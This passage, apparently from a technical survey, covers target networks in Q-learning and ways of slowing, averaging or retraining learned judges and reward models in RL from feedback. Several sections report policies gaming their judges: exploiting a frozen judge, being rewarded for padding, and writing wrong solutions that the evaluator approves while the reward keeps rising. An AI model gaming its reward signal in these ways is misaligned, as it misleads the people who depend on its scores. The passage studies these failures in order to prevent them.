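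For periodic copying, Lee and He bound the error after T copies. In their bound, the starting error is multiplied by γ with each copy, and the error from each imperfect fit fades at the same rate. At γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the starting error remains after 44 copies, but fitting errors can add up to about ten times a single fitting error, apart from a constant that depends on the features. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the desired accuracy, as it does without a target network, so by this measure the target network does not speed up learning.

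The averaged method seemed somewhat steadier in their simulations. On a problem with ten states, its errors were larger at first, then smaller and less variable between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Periodic copying every 40 steps also ended with smaller errors, but they had to reduce its learning rate from cycle to cycle because the error otherwise fluctuated in some runs. They chose the settings by trial and error on problems with two or three features, so these results are weak evidence about large networks.

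In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) cover the harder cases of off-policy data and nonlinear networks, again for the value of a fixed policy. They find that the refresh period makes no difference to long-run convergence if the learning rate shrinks to zero. When steps are tiny, the online network hardly moves before the next copy, so freezing the target changes little. In the two-state example with η = 0.001, fifty updates toward a frozen target multiply w by 1.039, and fifty ordinary updates multiply it by 1.041.

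With a constant learning rate, the refresh period does matter. Let T be the largest factor by which one ordinary update can multiply the error, and F the same factor for the fully fitted update. Fellows and colleagues prove that the expected error after a copy is at most C times the error before it, plus a term for noise, where

C = s T + (1 + s) F, with s = (1 − ηh)^(M − 1)

and h is the curvature of the loss in its slowest direction. As M grows, s goes to zero and C approaches F. If F is below 1, some finite M therefore brings C below 1 even when T is above 1, meaning that the ordinary method may diverge. The authors plot a case with F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Their formula then requires at least 28 updates between copies if the curvature is 1, and at least 275 if it is 0.1. The weakest direction sets the period because the online network takes longest to fit the target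 there.

These periods are sufficient but may be longer than necessary. At M = 1 the bound gives T + 2F, although the true factor is at most T. Convergence is also only approximate, because noise keeps the estimate moving within some distance of the solution when the learning rate is constant. A smaller learning rate reduces that distance but calls for a longer refresh period.

Fellows and colleagues tested the prediction on Baird's counterexample, a small problem known for making off-policy learning diverge. All rewards are zero, and the linear estimates can represent the correct values. The data include all states equally often, but the policy under evaluation always moves to one particular state and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the estimates diverged when the target was refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 steps. They diverged more slowly at 5 and 10 than at 1, and converged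 at refresh periods of 500 steps and above.

The usual version of Baird's counterexample has seven states and eight parameters, so the estimates can match any set of targets in all states at once. Each complete fit then reduces the largest error by a factor of γ. In the two-state example, by contrast, a perfect fit at A still leaves the estimate at B wrong, and the next target comes from B.

The same paper proves that adding terms to the loss can always make the fully fitted update shrink errors without changing the final solution, much as Asadi and colleagues found for their penalty. In practice, such terms do not stabilize the two-state example. With a penalty of strength λ on the distance between w and w̄, the refresh factor becomes (2γ + λ)/(1 + λ). At γ = 0.9, it falls from 1.8 toward 1 as λ increases, but never reaches 1. The more general form that Fellows and colleagues propose brings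 the factor below 1 only at settings that make the curvature of the loss negative, where gradient descent would move away from the fit.

### Proofs for Q-learning itself

Q-learning also takes a maximum over actions, so the policy under evaluation changes as the estimates change. In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) treats this as a system that switches between matrices. The actions that currently look best determine which matrix multiplies the errors at each step. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the errors vanish regardless of the order in which the matrices are applied.

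Lee assumes linear estimates, data that include every state and action, and a constant learning rate small enough for the online parameters to settle when the target is frozen. The main analysis uses the average update, without sampling noise. If the fully fitted update has a joint spectral radius below 1, periodic copying converges for all sufficiently long refresh periods, and a moving average converges for all sufficiently small mixing rates above zero. Both converge to the exact solution of the original equations. At a mixing rate of zero, the target never moves, so its initial error remains.

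The theorem gives no general formula for how long or how small is enough. It also covers the reverse case, where ordinary Q-learning has a joint spectral radius below 1 and the fully fitted update has one above 1. The guarantee then holds for short periods but not for long ones. A radius above 1 means that some sequence of matrices would make errors grow, although a particular training run may never produce that sequence. Periods in between need a separate check, even when both extremes are stable.

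Changing the estimate for B from 2w to −2w in the two-state example shows how a slow target can cause divergence. At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, ordinary updates multiply w by 0.72 and converge quickly. With periodic copying, the refresh factor is −1.8 + 2.8 × 0.9^M, and its absolute value exceeds 1 only when M is 12 or more. With a long period, the online parameter moves nearly all the way to a target on the opposite side of zero, and each copy lands farther from zero than the last. Ordinary updates take only a small step in that direction before the target changes.

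A moving average converges in this case. At α = 0.04, the error shrinks by about 7% per update. Copying every 50 updates has about the same average lag but multiplies the error by −1.79 at each copy. The moving average blends overshoots in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. Lee's theorem does not cover this case because its condition on the fully fitted update, which is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, fails here.

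In *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026), Lee sets the new target at each refresh to a weighted average of the results that refresh periods of 1, 2, 3 and more updates would have given. Period M has weight (1 − λ)λ^(M − 1), so the average period is 1/(1 − λ). Solving one set of linear equations gives this average. The guarantees again hold when λ is small, where the method behaves like ordinary Q-learning, and when λ is near 1, where it behaves like the fully fitted update. In the example with −2w, a fixed period of 20 multiplies the error by −1.46, but a geometric average with a mean period of 20 multiplies it by −0.93 and converges. In the original example with 2w, the averaged method still diverges.

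Slow targets measurably delay learning when it would be stable without them. For Q-learning that stores a separate value for each state and action and updates all of them together, Lee derives an error factor of γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)^M per refresh. This factor falls as M grows, so each refresh removes more error, but refreshes happen less often. The table below converts the factor into a number of updates and compares the result with the two-state example, both at γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1.

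| Refresh period M | Two-state example: error doubles every | Table of values: error halves every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no separate target) | 9 updates | 69 updates |
| 10 | 17 updates | 103 updates |
| 50 | 59 updates | 331 updates |
| 1,000 | 1,179 updates | 6,579 updates |

Adding a target network with a refresh period of 1,000 slows the divergence about 131-fold and the convergence about 95-fold. The refresh period alone is not enough to tell whether it is slowing divergence or convergence.

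None of these theorems covers DQN as people run it, with a deep network, a maximum over actions and a replay buffer whose contents change with the agent's behavior. Fellows and colleagues allow nonlinear networks but assume that the estimates stay in a region where their bounds hold. For full-scale systems, the evidence comes from ablations, which remove one component and compare the results.

### What the ablations measured

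Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on five Atari games with and without the target network, and with and without the replay buffer. Each agent trained for 10 million frames. The table gives the best average score each version reached at any evaluation.

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
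| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

With replay, adding the target network raised the score in every game, by 21% in Enduro, about 32% in Breakout and Space Invaders, and 82% in River Raid. In Seaquest the score was 3.5 times as high. Removing replay lowered the score more than removing the target network did in every game except Seaquest. Instability lowered the scores of the agents without a target network, but they still learned.

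The table reports the best evaluation, so an agent that peaked early and then lost its skill would keep its peak score. The comparison is good evidence that the target network helped DQN reach higher scores within 10 million frames, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents later collapsed.

A later experiment found no benefit from adding a target network. In *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) developed Action Value Gradient (AVG), a method for robots with little memory. AVG learns from each experience once, as it arrives, and then discards it. The researchers added a target network with a moving-average update and varied the mixing rate from 0 to 1. Only large mixing rates performed about as well as AVG without a target network, while smaller rates, which make the target change more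 slowly, hindered learning.

AVG gets its stability from other components. On a simulated humanoid, the targets ranged from −20 to 8,000 during training, and such different scales can produce enormous gradients. AVG therefore rescales the observations, divides the error in each update by a running estimate of its typical size, and scales the features in the network's last hidden layer to unit length. Vasan and colleagues saw very large gradients in a run without these measures, which failed to learn. Using all three together gave the best overall results.

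In DQN without replay, adding a target network raised scores in all five games and tripled them in Breakout. AVG, which also has no replay, gained nothing from one. The tasks and algorithms differ, but AVG's normalization is a plausible reason, since it also limits how far one update can move the estimates. A target network alone was not enough in the robot tasks. Soft actor-critic, which normally uses both replay and target networks, failed when Vasan and colleagues cut its replay buffer to a single experience. Adding the same normalization helped it in two tasks, but it still failed or diverged in others.

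AVG is simpler than the full soft actor-critic but needs more data. The two reached comparable scores on several standard tasks, but AVG trained for 10 million steps and the full soft actor-critic for 1 million. AVG discards each experience after one use, which probably explains most of that difference. Vasan and colleagues also searched 300 combinations of settings, and they describe AVG as sensitive to these choices.

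Other methods drop the target network and instead change the target formula or the network itself. DeepMellow (Kim, Asadi and colleagues, 2019) replaces the maximum over actions with a softer function. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 0, the maximum is 1, while the softer function gives about 0.86 at a moderate setting. An error that makes one action look too good therefore affects the target less. The researchers argued that the delay from a target network slows learning and that the softer function makes the delay unnecessary.

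CrossQ, by Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues (2024), removes the target network from soft actor-critic and adds batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch. It processes current and next states together so that both get the same rescaling. With one update per step of experience, it matched or exceeded the data efficiency of leading methods that used 20. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues remove both the target network and the replay buffer. Their method normalizes the network's layers and collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel, and they report training up to 50 times faster than DQN. Much of that speed comes from parallel simulation, so the figure does not isolate the effect of removing the target network.

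The newer results are consistent with the original ablation. A target network helped a 2015 design that had few other ways to limit large, correlated updates. It adds less to designs that control the size of updates more directly, and its lag is harder to justify there.

### Where the comparison with judges breaks down

Q-learning has a reward that corrects its estimates, which a judge may not have. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and pays a reward of 1 each time. At γ = 0.9 its value is 10. If the estimate starts at 50, the first fully fitted update takes it to 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, the next takes it to 42.4, and it eventually converges to 10. The reward determines where the estimate settles, and the discount makes it converge. Ahilan shows that, for a fixed policy, one exact update of all states shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous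 size, so only one set of values can stay unchanged.

If the reward is zero and γ is 1, the earlier loop has a gain of 1. The target is then the estimate itself, so an estimate of 50 stays at 50 and an estimate of 10 stays at 10. A judge that learns only to reproduce its own verdicts is in a similar position, because any standard it starts with is consistent with its training data.

A target network preserves the solution of the original update. This is an advantage in Q-learning because that solution already depends on real rewards. Slowing a judge also leaves the loop's self-consistent standards unchanged, including any that allow padding.

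The comparison with Q-learning is closest when the judge and the policy share parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4. It is weaker for a separate judge that learns from human labels, because the labels do not rise when the judge's scores rise, so the judge is not bootstrapping. Averaging can still reduce the noise in that judge's updates, but the proofs about bootstrapped targets do not apply.

The fully fitted update also works differently with a judge. In Q-learning, the online network fits a frozen set of numbers by ordinary regression, so training longer within a period brings it closer to the intended answer. A policy that trains against a frozen judge searches for outputs with high scores. Gao and colleagues found that such a search eventually lowers the gold reward, so a long refresh period can do damage before the next copy. Q-learning has a milder version of this problem because taking the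 maximum tends to select actions whose estimates are too high. If ten actions are all worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. A Q-learning agent can correct such an error by trying the action and receiving the real reward, but a policy that tries padding receives only the judge's score.

The convergence results suggest an experiment for judges. Developers could freeze the target judge, train the policy against it for one refresh period, train a new judge on the resulting outputs, and compare both judges with trusted labels. If the new judge reliably matches the labels better, slowing the target may suppress instability while the judge improves. If it matches them worse, a longer refresh period mainly postpones the failure. The labels must come from a source other than the two judges. In Q-learning, the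 environment's rewards fill that role.

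## Simulations in which true quality is known

In a simulation, researchers can check a judge against true quality at any point in a run. Sarr built a simulation small enough to calculate every result exactly and used it to compare several ways of slowing a judge. Wolf and colleagues used small language models and a gold reward model to test directly whether averaging judges from successive rounds helps. Sarr's judge learns from the policy's outputs without seeing their true quality, while each new judge in Wolf and colleagues' study gets fresh labels from the gold reward model.

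### A world of 4,096 outputs

An output in Sarr's experiment is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are separate small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Pretraining gives the judge a partly correct ranking of the outputs to start with.

The program can list every output, so it calculates the policy's expected true quality by weighting each output's quality by its probability. It also calculates the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. Alignment is 1 when the judge ranks the outputs perfectly and near 0 when its ranking is unrelated to true quality. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is 0 when the policy always writes the same output and about 8.3 when all 4,096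 outputs are equally likely.

In the baseline, the judge learns from the policy's outputs after every policy update. Sarr ran it five times, changing only the random seed. True quality rose sharply in the first iteration and then almost stopped rising. By the third iteration, the policy wrote nearly the same output every time. The judge's alignment fell, but its average score for the policy's outputs kept rising until the end. The judge had become more lenient, a risk that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also describes for models that check their own answers.

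The table gives the mean results at the end of the runs. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the truth-anchored judge each method closed.

| Method | True quality | Judge alignment | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, judge updated every time | 1.594 | 0.449 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 | 3% |
| Average score of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 | 25% |
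| Periodic reset toward the pretrained judge | 1.770 | 0.718 | 28% |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 | 51% |
| The same, with a small labeled correction | 1.977 | 0.715 | 62% |
| Truth-anchored judge | 2.214 | 0.993 | 100% |

The truth-anchored judge has direct access to true quality throughout training, so it is an upper bound, not a method developers could use. It shows that much better outputs existed and that the policy could learn to write them. The labeled correction uses far less information about true quality. At intervals, it trains the judge on a small random sample of outputs labeled with their true quality.

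### Why both extremes lost to the slow judge

A frozen judge keeps its initial errors, and the policy settles on outputs that the judge overrates. The baseline judge keeps training, but on a shrinking set of outputs. Once the policy writes only a few sequences, the judge no longer trains on the others, and its scores for them change as a side effect of training on those few. With one judge update per ten policy updates, the judge loses less of its initial accuracy, and the policy's entropy stays above zero for longer. Sarr concludes that slower judge updates give the policy more time to search before training narrows it to a few outputs.

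That accounts for the advantage over the baseline better than for the advantage over the frozen judge. The slow judge learned nothing about true quality from its updates and ended with a lower alignment than the frozen one (0.674 against 0.718), yet its policy was better by 0.30. The slow judge may have been more accurate on the outputs the policy wrote, which are the only ones the policy learns from, while alignment counts all 4,096 outputs equally. Another possibility is that any moderate change in the judge can push the policy away from a poor output it has settled on. The periodic resets fit this second explanation, since they ended with the same alignment as the frozen judge but a quality 0.16 higher. A useful control would be to make random changes to a frozen judge, of about the same size as the slow judge's updates. If they helped just as much, the judge's learning would not be the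 cause.

The slow judge also takes only a tenth as many updates in the same run, so its higher alignment could mean that it is earlier in the same decline. Its higher quality is harder to explain this way, because most baseline runs reached their final level in the first iteration and did not improve beyond it.

Some of the slow judge's gain in mean quality comes from avoiding one bad run. Four baseline seeds ended at roughly the same level and the fifth ended much lower. The ensemble, which averages the scores of several judges, removed this outlier without raising the level of the other runs. If the ensemble's mean of 1.747 is close to that level, the bad run ended near 0.98. Avoiding such a run is then worth about 0.15, nearly half of the total gain of 0.32. The remaining 0.17 is an improvement on the baseline's good runs.

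The choice of settings adds uncertainty to the comparison. Sarr tried judge updates every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, ensembles of 3 and 5 judges, and resets every 3 and 5 iterations, and reported the best version of each. The labeled correction was tried with three update intervals and two sizes of labeled set, so its reported result is the best of six. By the estimate above, the mean of five baseline runs has a standard error of about 0.15. If the other methods vary as much, picking the best of six settings, rather than the best of three as for slow updates alone, adds about 0.06 to the reported mean even if the correction has no effect. The observed difference was 0.065, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the correction improves on slow updates alone.

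*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives better evidence for small corrections. It rewarded a language model based on the model's answers to questions about its own solutions. In long runs, accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including true answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the drop.

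Sarr's experiment tests slower updates, not parameter averaging. With an EMA target, the online judge still learns from every batch, and the target eventually drifts as fast as that judge. A judge that updates a tenth as often takes fewer steps. The result therefore supports limiting how fast a judge learns from unlabeled outputs, but averaging a fast-learning judge could do worse. The experiment is also one researcher's study of one tiny world and one type of network, so its numbers can't be used to choose the update interval for a language model.

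### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues used language models from the open Pythia family and instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for research on human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion, while the judges had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A judge could therefore approximate the gold reward but probably not reproduce it.

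Each of the four rounds used 6,000 steps of policy training and new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. Most settings had eight seeds, and one had four. Every 300 steps, the researchers measured the gold reward on 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

They varied three things:

- The judge's training data could be the newest labels only, the pooled labels from all rounds, or a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data.
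- The reward could come from the newest judge or from a combination of all the judges so far.
- The policy could start each round from the original fine-tuned model, from the end of the previous round, or from a blend of earlier parameters.

For the second choice, they compared three combinations. With k judges, the mean and worst-case rewards for an answer are

mean reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

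worst-case reward = min(R₁, R₂, …, R_k)

The third combination averages the judges' parameters in the same way, φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_k) / k, and runs the resulting single model.

Retraining helped in every comparison that restarted the policy from the original model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the reward stayed positive beyond that point, whichever data the judge used. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth.

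Average scores hid some of the remaining error. The researchers rescaled the judge's and the gold model's scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their full distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. A judge can match the gold reward on average and still misrank the few answers with the highest scores, and training then makes those answers more common.

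### What pooling old data added

Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled judge had 4,000 labeled pairs, compared with 1,000 for a judge trained only on the newest labels, so the benefit could come from including older outputs or from having more data.

The sampled dataset helps separate these explanations, since it also covered all rounds but had only 1,000 pairs. It did only slightly better than the newest data alone and did not match pooling. Ensuring that no instruction appeared twice in the sample changed little. This suggests that the number of labels mattered more than their age. A judge trained on 4,000 new labels would have been a stronger test, but in practice those labels would cost four times as much.

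Pooling requires more computation, because the judge trains on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 without pooling. But training the judge is often a small part of the total computation. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, a 2025 study that also retrained judges between stages, policy training took 169 minutes per stage and retraining the judge took 52.

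Old outputs can also be usefully compared with new ones. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* alternates between updating a policy and updating a model that writes grading criteria. It keeps earlier answers in a replay buffer and pairs them with current ones. Alternating training averaged 69.5 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.4 to 68.7 when the two models were trained one after the other. This comparison changes the whole training schedule, so it does not isolate the effect of the buffer.

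### Why averaging across rounds added so little

Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the judges' parameters gave no clear gain over using the newest judge alone. Taking the mean of the judges' scores did not help significantly either. This is the most direct test described so far of averaging a judge over time in language-model training. However, each of the averaged versions was trained separately on one round's outputs, so they were probably much further apart than in an ordinary EMA.

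The average in round four gives each of the four judges a weight of 25%, so its mean age is 1.5 rounds. Suppose the first three judges reward padding and the fourth has learned to penalize it. If scores change roughly in proportion to parameters, only a quarter of that correction reaches the policy. The averaged judge can then still reward padding, even though the gold reward model has already supplied the evidence against it.

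A small calculation shows when such an average is worthwhile. Suppose that each judge's score for a current output has an independent random error with variance 1, and that the three older judges also overrate the output by the same amount B. The newest judge has an expected squared error of 1. The average of all four has

(3B/4)² + 1/4

Without the shared error, averaging reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.25. With a shared error of B = 2, averaging raises it to 2.5. Averaging helps only when B is below about 1.15, slightly more than the size of one judge's random error. A larger shared error is plausible, because the older judges were not trained on outputs like the current ones.

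This may be why the result differs from studies of judges trained on the same data. Those judges are about equally well informed, and averaging can cancel random differences between them, as in WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models. Wolf and colleagues point out that their judges learned from substantially different sets of answers. Pooling instead trains one judge on both the old comparisons and the evidence that corrects them.

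Combining judges worked better when the judges were larger. With 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the mean of the scores and the worst-case reward improved most, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling. The worst-case reward, which takes the lowest score, can preserve a correction that averaging dilutes. If three old judges give a padded answer a score of 3 and the newest gives it 1, the mean is 2.5 and the minimum is 1. A plain answer that scores 2 with every judge would lose to the padded answer under the mean but win under the minimum.

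Because the minimum uses the lowest score, a good new kind of answer can get a low reward if only the newest judge recognizes it. The method also needs all the scores on a common scale, since a judge whose scores are uniformly lower would always determine the reward. Two judge sizes are too few to tell whether the minimum's advantage continues to grow with judge size.

### Recovering an overoptimized policy

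An improved judge did not reliably repair a policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier judge. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same policy from round to round, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with labels sampled the same way, improved in every round.

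The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy. A judge can reward a better answer only if the policy writes one. If the policy writes good short answers 0.1% of the time, a batch of eight answers to one prompt will include one less than 1% of the time, so a corrected judge has almost nothing to reinforce. Delay is therefore more harmful than in the linear calculations, where a correction is as effective late in training as early.

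Blending the policy's parameters worked better than continuing from the latest ones. At the start of round k, the new starting point was

θₖ(start) = (1 − η) θₖ₋₁(start) + η θₖ₋₁(end)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and η sets the share taken from the end of the previous round. This has the same form as an EMA, applied to the policy instead of the judge. The blended policies improved steadily, particularly with the larger judge, but the method could not rescue the most overoptimized seeds. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. It discards the exploitation together with everything useful that the policy has learned, so each round can only go as far as one round of training allows.

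Repeated retraining might reach a stable judge, one that would stay the same if developers trained the policy against it and then retrained it on the new outputs. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem that guarantees convergence to such a judge if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. They expect reinforcement learning to violate this condition, because a slightly different judge can make a very different policy optimal.

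### Retraining on old labels or on the model's own

Developers often cannot buy new labels for every update. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the judge on its original labels but give more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a pair of answers, the ideal weight is the probability that the current policy writes both, divided by the probability that the original policy writes both.

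They first tested this on a policy that chooses a point in a square, where a known function with many peaks gives the true reward. The judge was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the whole function. With a fixed judge, the true reward rose, then fell as the policy moved into an area where the judge was inaccurate. Retraining the judge with the new weights every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the best reward in three stages. Old data were less useful here than in the experiments with pooled labels, probably because the small judge had to give up accuracy in one area to gain it in another. In the AlpacaFarm study, the judges had few labels, so even old labels helped.

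The language-model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. On a summarization task, a policy with 1 billion parameters won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries under ordinary training and 73.6% after three stages with retrained judges, averaged over three seeds. Much of the improvement may come from another part of the method, which moves the reference point of the policy's KL penalty to the latest policy at each new stage. In a comparison with one seed, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

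The reweighting was very weak. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues compressed the weights so strongly that a pair whose probability had fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ still counted about 90% as much as the pairs with the highest weights. The retrained judges therefore learned from nearly the same weighted data as the first judge.

They also compared retraining the judge after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples. Less frequent retraining gave a higher final gold reward, although more frequent retraining could help early on. This is not clear evidence for a slow judge, because the method also resets the network that estimates the policy's expected reward whenever the judge changes. That network was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset. With a short interval, the policy therefore spent most of its training with poor estimates, which could explain its lower final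 reward even if the more recent judges were better.

The same study tested a judge that learned from *pseudo-labels*, which are answers or preferences that a model produces and training treats as correct. The policy wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a second model grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group had at least four answers, the program labeled an answer from it as better than one from outside it. Retraining the judge this way gave a lower win rate than ordinary training with a fixed judge in three of four comparisons. On the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 57.1% with the retrained judge, varying widely between seeds, and 62.9% with the fixed judge. The pseudo-label runs used fewer training samples (200,000 against 300,000 for summarization), so the difference is not entirely due to the labels.

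Image generation provides a closer comparison of frozen and moving judges. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a model that creates images and also scores how well they match the prompt. They trained it with either a frozen copy of the judge or a judge that shared the policy's changing parameters. They used outside measures in place of an exact true reward. On GenEval, a benchmark of whether images match their prompts, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and by 9.4 with the moving one. Each result is based on five seeds.

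On 300 fixed pairs of good and bad images, the frozen judge ranked the good image higher 81% of the time throughout, while the moving judge's accuracy dropped to 63%. But the frozen judge became much less reliable on the policy's new images, where its rank correlation with a panel of outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. A fixed test set would have missed this because only the policy's images had changed.

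Chen and Pan next tried to refresh the frozen judge between rounds of 2,000 policy steps by training it on its own labels for current images. Agreement with the outside panel recovered after each refresh and then declined again, and the median peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. Copying the newest parameters at regular intervals would not solve this problem if the online judge learned only from its own labels.

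In an intermediate design, the judge followed the policy's parameters for the first 250 steps and then stayed fixed. GenEval fell by 4.6 points, less than with either extreme, although the runs come from a separate part of the study and may not be directly comparable. Like the slow judge in the 4,096-output world, this one changed a little but not continuously. Adding outside scores for one in sixteen images after the judge was frozen turned the loss into a gain of 4.9 points, a larger effect than that of choosing when to freeze the judge.

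Self-updating judges sometimes do better than frozen ones. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a language model learned to solve problems and verify solutions together, using filtered samples to train the verifier. Joint training gave better results than a frozen verifier on all five benchmarks. As the solutions changed, the frozen verifier's error rate rose while the updated verifier's fell. Filtering may have kept enough errors out of the training data to make the updates useful.

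### Fast judges with a steady supply of true labels

The strongest case for a fast judge comes from a simulation in which every update includes new evidence about the true reward. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 simulated human choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, made the choices. It scored both answers and picked one at random, with odds set by the scores, so the labels were noisy, as human choices are.

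They compared judges trained at different intervals. One judge trained once, on choices between answers from the original policy. Another started afresh after every 400 batches (25,600 choices) and learned from all the data collected so far. A third updated after every batch of 64 choices, and its newest version gave the reward immediately. Both schedules that included the policy's new answers did much better than training once. The best version also chose the comparisons about which its judge was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result of training once on 200,000.

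Fast updates alone did not prevent instability. Earlier online methods lost performance after some number of batches, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the loss. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small positive number to the policy's training signal for each of the two answers being compared. If the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, the signals are ordinarily +0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.05 makes them +0.25 and −0.15, so training discourages the losing answer less strongly. With this change, performance continued to improve without a lower learning rate.

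The method keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters and penalizes the policy for moving far from it, but it doesn't average the judge's parameters. The experiment therefore shows that training can be stable with a rapidly changing judge when true labels arrive continually and the policy's updates are restrained. None of the compared methods averaged the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have worked even better.

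## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Wolf and colleagues averaged judges from successive rounds of retraining and found no clear gain over using the newest judge alone. The original form of the method comes from *WARM* (weight averaged reward models) by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024). They trained several reward models side by side on the same data and averaged their weights, or parameters, to produce a single model.

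WARM keeps the averaged judge fixed while the policy trains against it, so it does not slow a learning judge. It is still relevant because a moving average of the judge also averages parameters, and the WARM experiments show which errors this averaging removes.

### How the method works

All the reward models start from one language model, which the researchers pre-trained on general text and then fine-tuned to write summaries. They add an output layer that turns the model's internal features into a score, and train that layer before changing the other parameters. They then train several copies on the same labeled pairs of summaries and average the copies' parameters with equal weight.

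Averaging copies that were all trained the same way would gain nothing, because they would end up nearly identical. Ramé and colleagues therefore vary the order of the data, the learning rate (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and the dropout rate, which is the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step (5% or 10%). They also start some copies from earlier points in the summary fine-tuning, such as step 8,000 instead of step 12,000. Each additional judge requires another training run of 10,000 steps, but no extra compute once the policy starts training.

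### Why two networks can have a working average

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Suppose a small judge has two internal units, one that detects relevance and has an output weight of 1, and one that detects repetition and has an output weight of −1. A second judge has the same units and output weights in the opposite order, so the two judges give any answer identical scores. But in their average, each unit responds half to relevance and half to repetition, and both output weights are (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so every answer scores zero.

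Networks trained from scratch can differ in this way and in many others, and averaging them fails even if they start from the same random parameters. Copies that share pre-training already have most of their features when their runs separate. Fine-tuning then moves the parameters a fairly short distance, and the points between two copies also work as judges. Fitting the output layer first helps because a random one would distort the features early in training.

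This property is called linear mode connectivity. Let Acc be the share of test pairs in which a judge scores the preferred answer at least as high as the other one. Two judges with parameters φ₁ and φ₂ are linearly connected if, for every c between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − c) φ₁ + c φ₂) ≥ (1 − c) Acc(φ₁) + c Acc(φ₂)

For example, if the two judges are right on 76.0% and 76.4% of pairs, the model made by averaging their weights equally must be right on at least 76.2%. This is an observation about particular networks, not a theorem. It rules out a bad average but doesn't guarantee one that beats the better judge.

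Ramé and colleagues checked the inequality on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that had not contributed to the training data. It held for judges that differed in data order, learning rate or starting point. The averaged judges usually did better than the inequality requires, especially when the two original judges differed more. But the gains were small, with all the accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

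### Averaging parameters and averaging scores

With clean labels, averaging the judges' parameters and averaging their scores gave very similar accuracies. The two methods differ more when a feature has to pass through several layers to affect the score.

Suppose one layer detects a feature and the next layer gives it a weight in the score. A judge that has learned the feature has a parameter of 1 in both layers, and a judge that hasn't has 0 in both. With one judge of each kind, averaging the scores gives the feature a weight of 0.5. Averaging the parameters gives 0.5 in each layer, so the feature's weight in the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

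More generally, suppose each training run learns the feature with probability p. With many judges, averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p, and averaging parameters gives it a weight of p². With k judges, the expected weight after averaging parameters is p² + p(1 − p)/k.

| Chance that a run learns the feature | Weight after averaging scores | Averaging parameters, 2 judges | Averaging parameters, 6 judges | Averaging parameters, many judges |
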